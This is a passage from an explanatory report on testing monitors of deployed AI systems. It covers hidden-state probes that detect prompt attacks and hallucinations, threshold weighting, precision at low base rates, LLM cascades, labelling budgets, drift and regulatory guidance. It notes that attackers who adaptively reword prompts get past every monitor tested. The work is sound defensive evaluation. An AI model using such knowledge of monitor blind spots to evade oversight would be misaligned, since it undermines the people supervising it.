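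| Long attacks | no | no | 3.0% | 6.1% |

Attackers who adapt their wording to get past a monitor remained a problem for every method tested.

The probe flagged fewer than 1 in 100 ordinary short prompts but about 1 in 15 hard negatives, which were harmless security questions such as a request to explain how a past data breach happened. Multi-turn attacks were harder to catch than short ones, and the training data contained only 41 multi-turn attacks.

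Some of these sets are small. Every false-alarm rate for the multi-turn security conversations is a multiple of 1/61, which suggests that there were 61 conversations. The probe's 11.5% would then be seven false alarms, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 6% and 22%.

Kramár and colleagues also had to remove 1,711 of 2,147 long attack prompts from their test data, because those prompts contained attack requests that also appeared in the short training prompts. If they had been left in, the test would partly have measured whether the probe recognised requests it had already seen.

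### Setting the threshold

To choose a threshold, the researchers first decided how much each kind of mistake mattered:

weighted error = Σ (weight × error rate) / Σ weights

A false alarm on an ordinary prompt had a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless security question 2. Attacks are very rare in real traffic, so even a low false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts would affect far more people than the attacks do. False alarms on harmless security questions had the lowest weight because inconveniencing the occasional security researcher seemed acceptable.

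They first gave missed attacks a weight of 1. The resulting threshold produced few false alarms but let through an extremely high share of attacks, so they raised the weight to 5. A firm should expect to adjust its weights too, because weights are hard to judge until someone converts them into numbers of missed errors and false alarms. It should make that adjustment on validation data, before anyone sees the test results.

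The researchers deliberately set the threshold on different kinds of prompt from those in the test. The ordinary short prompts in the validation set had nothing to do with coding, while those in the test set were all about coding. Both sets of short prompts came from a different Google product from the ordinary traffic used in training. If the two sets had been alike, the test would have shown only how well the threshold worked on familiar traffic, but a deployed monitor also receives prompts that nobody anticipated.

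The separation may not have been complete. The main text reserves long prompts for testing, but an appendix also lists validation samples for them.

A firm can copy this design by setting the threshold on customer-service answers from spring and testing it on autumn answers that include a new product line. The result shows how well the threshold works when the traffic changes. Before using the monitor, the firm should set the threshold again on recent labelled answers from its own traffic and check it on a separate sample.

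The test data should also stay out of routine tuning. *Grounding Probes* estimates that its experiments scored about 944 configurations on the same test split. Picking the best combination of observer and blending weight on that split overstated AUROC by only about 0.002, because the leading options were similar. The inflation could be much larger if the test set contained a few dozen errors instead of several hundred.

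### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a system gives 10,000 answers, of which 2% are wrong, and a monitor has a recall of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The monitor flags 140 of the 200 wrong answers and 980 of the 9,800 correct ones, so only 12.5% of the 1,120 flagged answers are actually wrong.

This share is called precision. If p is the share of answers that are wrong, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then

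precision = p × r / [p × r + (1 − p) × f]

Precision depends heavily on p, which researchers call the base rate. With the same monitor and 10,000 answers:

| Share of answers that are wrong | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 | 990 | 7% |
| 2% | 140 | 980 | 12.5% |
| 10% | 700 | 900 | 44% |
| 35% | 2,450 | 650 | 79% |

The last row matches the share of hallucinations in the RAGTruth test set. A firm that chooses a monitor based on its RAGTruth result and uses it on a system that is wrong 2% of the time should expect far more false alarms per error caught, even if the recall and false-alarm rate stay the same.

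In *Grounding Probes*, only about 10% of the answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were wrong. This low base rate helps explain why the default threshold did so badly on them. The 14B probe's F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.76 on the whole test set but only about 0.40 on those answers. Its AUROC, which doesn't depend directly on the base rate, fell much less, so the problem would have been hard to see from AUROC alone.

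A precision of 12.5% can still be useful. Employees find an error in one of every eight flagged answers they check, compared with one in fifty answers picked at random. At five minutes per answer, finding an error takes 40 minutes instead of more than four hours. The same precision would be unacceptable if each flag blocked a payment or accused someone of deception.

Raising the threshold makes flags more reliable but quickly lowers recall. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, the monitor in this example has an AUROC of 0.90. For half its flags to mark real errors, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.4%. At that threshold it would catch only about 40 of the 200 errors.

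### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

A second check can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose a language model reviews the 1,120 flagged answers, confirms 80% of the real errors and wrongly confirms 10% of the false alarms. That leaves 112 correct flags and 98 false ones, so precision rises from 12.5% to 53%, while overall recall falls from 70% to 56%. The language model reads only 11% of the answers. These figures assume that the language model doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the probe, which a firm would have to check.

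Kramár and colleagues used a different arrangement, a cascade with two thresholds. The system accepts the probe's classification if the probe's score is below the lower threshold or above the upper one. It sends everything in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash and uses that model's classification. The language model can therefore catch attacks that the probe would have narrowly missed, as well as remove false alarms.

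Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower weighted error than using the probe alone (2.64%) or Flash alone (2.04%). Sending a random 8% would have given an error of about 2.59%, so the gain came from choosing the prompts on which the probe was least certain. Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash made the results worse.

A probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model because it reuses hidden states that Gemini has already computed. The researchers report that a cascade can beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. They also cite earlier research published by Anthropic, in which a similar combination kept most of the language model's performance and cost little more than the probe.

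The exact size of the benefit is uncertain because the error bars are wide and mostly overlap, and because the researchers plotted the results by trying many thresholds on the test data. They also give the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

A cascade doesn't always help. *Grounding Probes* tested one that ran a text-only detector first and replaced its score with the probe's when the detector was uncertain. AUROC rose by 0.02 to 0.03, but the best achievable F1 fell by 0.03 to 0.04 because no single threshold suited both sets of scores. Averaging the two scores for every answer worked better. The Gemini cascade avoids the threshold problem because Flash returns a verdict instead of a score.

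### How many answers to label

Recall is the hardest of these figures to measure, because only wrong answers count towards it. To estimate a recall of r to within e, with 95% confidence, a firm needs about

n = 1.96² × r × (1 − r) / e²

known errors. For a recall of 70% and a margin of 5 percentage points, n is 323. If 2% of answers are wrong, the firm would have to label about 16,000 random answers to find that many. At five minutes each, this would take one person about 1,350 hours, or more than eight months of full-time work.

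A sample of 1,000 answers would contain about 20 errors, so the estimated share of errors the monitor catches would have a margin of 20 percentage points either way. The firm couldn't tell a monitor that catches half the errors from one that catches 90% of them. Results for a single department are even less certain, so the firm can use them to spot a serious failure but not to rank departments with similar results.

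Other figures need fewer labels. If precision is 12.5%, about 170 flagged answers are enough to estimate it to within 5 points. The false-alarm rate is also relatively easy to measure, since 98% of the answers in a random sample are correct. A firm that only wants to know how much staff time the monitor will waste can find out in a few days.

### What stratified sampling can save

Stratified sampling means dividing the answers into groups, labelling a different share of each, and then adjusting for the unequal shares. Flagged answers contain more errors, so testers may want to label as many of them as unflagged ones.

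Suppose the monitor has scored 100,000 answers, with the same error rates as before, flagging 11,200 and leaving 88,800 unflagged. Staff label 1,000 answers from each group. They should find about 125 errors among the flagged answers and about 7 among the unflagged ones. If they pool these results, recall appears to be 95%, although it is 70%.

Weighting each labelled answer by the number of answers it represents corrects this. Each flagged answer represents 11.2 answers and each unflagged answer 88.8, so the estimates become about 1,400 errors caught and 600 missed. The estimates are now right on average, but they depend heavily on those few unflagged errors. By chance, staff might find anywhere from 2 to 12 of them, which would put the estimated recall anywhere from 89% down to 57%.

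Dividing the sample by flag therefore saves fewer labels than it seems to. Even with the best possible split between the two groups, measuring recall to within 5 points would take almost 15,000 labels in this example, because most of the uncertainty comes from the errors the monitor missed. Adding a third group for answers just below the threshold would reduce the total to about 12,000.

The firm needs even fewer labels if it knows where its errors are. If a tenth of the traffic, such as contract questions, produced 90% of the errors, and recall were the same everywhere, about 6,000 well-chosen labels would be enough. The firm would still have to label some of the other traffic to find out if errors had become more common there.

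Labelling only the answers the monitor flags is the worst option, because missed errors aren't counted and recall appears to be 100%. Customer complaints have a similar bias because they leave out errors that customers didn't notice.

### Cheaper methods to compare against

A probe is worth maintaining only if it beats simpler methods on the firm's own answers. Token probability is the obvious baseline for any firm that runs its own model, because the model already computes it. An LLM judge costs more to run, but it doesn't need access to the model's internals and can output an explanation with its verdict.

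A fair comparison requires tuning the judge as well as the probe. Kramár and colleagues wrote eight alternative prompts for their judge, but none reduced both false alarms and missed attacks compared with the original. In *Grounding Probes*, the smallest judge almost never labelled an answer unsupported. Its F1 was 0.24, partly because the researchers used the same default threshold of 0.5 for every method. A firm that uses its labels to set the probe's threshold should also use them to set the judge's.

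The fairest comparison tests every method on the same answers and allows each the same number of flags, since staff can check only so many answers. It should also count the errors that only one method caught. Suppose a probe catches 226 of 323 errors and a judge catches 210. If the probe alone caught 40 and the judge alone caught 24, the difference of 16 is only about twice what chance would typically produce. If the probe caught everything the judge did and 16 more, the same totals would be much stronger evidence that the probe is better.

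If one method catches errors that the other misses, that is also a reason to combine the two methods. Srey and colleagues found that adding measures based on token probability as extra inputs to a hidden-state probe reliably improved its scores on new examples from the training datasets.

A monitor's speed matters if customers are waiting. On a data-centre GPU, the second models in *Grounding Probes* took between 60 and 198 milliseconds per answer, and the text-only detector took 81 milliseconds. Methods that generate several more answers to the same question take seconds.

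### When to test again

A monitor can stop working even if nobody changes it, because its scores depend on everything that affects the hidden states.

| Change | What can go wrong | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric precision | The hidden states shift slightly | Stored answers with their existing labels |
| Prompt template | The separating direction moves, and the model may answer differently | Stored answers and a new sample |
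| Model version | The probe's weights no longer fit | A retrained probe on new answers |
| Document store | New topics appear and old labels become outdated | A new sample, with stored answers relabelled |

Numeric precision is the number of bits the software uses to store each number. Engineers often reduce it to save memory, and the model's answers may look the same afterwards. During the development of *Grounding Probes*, the researchers accidentally used different precisions for training and testing, and AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16. A drop of 0.16 would lower a monitor's AUROC from 0.89 to 0.73.

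A firm can catch this kind of fault by running a fixed set of a few hundred labelled answers through the system after every software update and comparing the new scores with the old ones. Small differences between machines shouldn't matter much, since in the same study, moving the calculation to a rented machine left the AUROC unchanged to four decimal places.

When a firm moves to a new model version, it can retrain the probe on its existing labels, but it needs new labelled answers for the test because the new version will write different answers and make different mistakes. A firm that uses a second model as the reader has to retrain the probe only when it replaces the reader. For *Grounding Probes*, computing the new hidden states took under an hour per model, plus a search for the best layer if the new model was of an unfamiliar type.

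### Watching for drift when labels arrive late

Traffic can also change gradually, which engineers call drift. The shop may not learn that its chatbot gave the wrong return period until a customer brings the shoes back three weeks later, and some errors are never found. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists late, costly or missing labels among the main obstacles to checking whether a system still works.

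The share of answers flagged is available immediately, but it is a weak indicator of errors. If the example system gives 1,000 answers a day, the monitor should flag about 112, and chance alone will move the daily count between roughly 92 and 132. The expected count rises only to 124 if the share of wrong answers doubles to 4%, and falls only to 106 if recall drops from 70% to 40%, so either change could go unnoticed for weeks.

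The count is steadier over 20 days. If errors doubled, it would rise from about 2,240 to 2,480, well outside the normal range, but it would rise by the same amount if the false-alarm rate went from 10% to 11.2%. An unusual count is therefore a reason to label more answers, and a normal one is weak evidence that the monitor still works.

The firm can also track answer length, topic mix and the average hidden state. A sudden change in any of them shows that the monitor is receiving unfamiliar material, but not whether its ranking has become less accurate.

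Labelling a small random sample of answers every week fills some of the gap. If staff label 100 answers a week, they will know the false-alarm rate to within about 2 points after three months. Recall takes much longer to measure because 100 answers contain only about two errors. After a year, its margin of error would still be about 9 points.

When labels arrive late, last week's answers will look better than last spring's, because customers have had less time to discover the errors. A fair comparison counts only errors found within a fixed period after each answer, such as 30 days. Feedback forms are a poor substitute for labels from a random sample. A participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops warned that users tend to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy.

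The firm should decide in advance what result will trigger action, such as a false-alarm rate above 15% for two months in a row, and who can switch the monitor off. Without a preset limit, people can easily explain away each bad month as a fluke.

### Official guidance

Official guidance can help a firm organise this work, but it doesn't yet define an adequate test. In a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, drawing on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers, Rao and colleagues found no trusted standards for methods of monitoring AI systems in use. Practitioners repeatedly asked for more guidance, and were unsure how to set a performance baseline or how far a system could deviate from it before someone should step in. The report doesn't prescribe solutions to these problems.

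The logs a firm needs to test a monitor on a random sample of real traffic may contain personal information, and the firm may not be allowed to share them with an outside evaluator or a monitoring vendor.

Banks have longer experience of validating statistical models. In April 2026, three US regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on the subject, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The new guidance covers testing during development, checks on whether a model's design is sound, and comparisons of its estimates with what happened. It also covers products bought from vendors. But it isn't enforceable, and it excludes generative AI because the technology is new and changing quickly.

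The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. A probe that turns a language model's hidden states into a risk score arguably fits that definition, even though the guidance excludes the language model itself. The regulators planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of generative AI, which might settle whether the guidance covers such probes.

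Bank examiners already have some material on newer systems. OCC (2026) sets out a framework for examining banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence", including in customer service and fraud detection. It covers testing, performance monitoring and human oversight. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the umbrella group for US state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of the country's banks, has published questions examiners may ask about AI and documents they may request. The group also sorts AI uses into tiers by risk.
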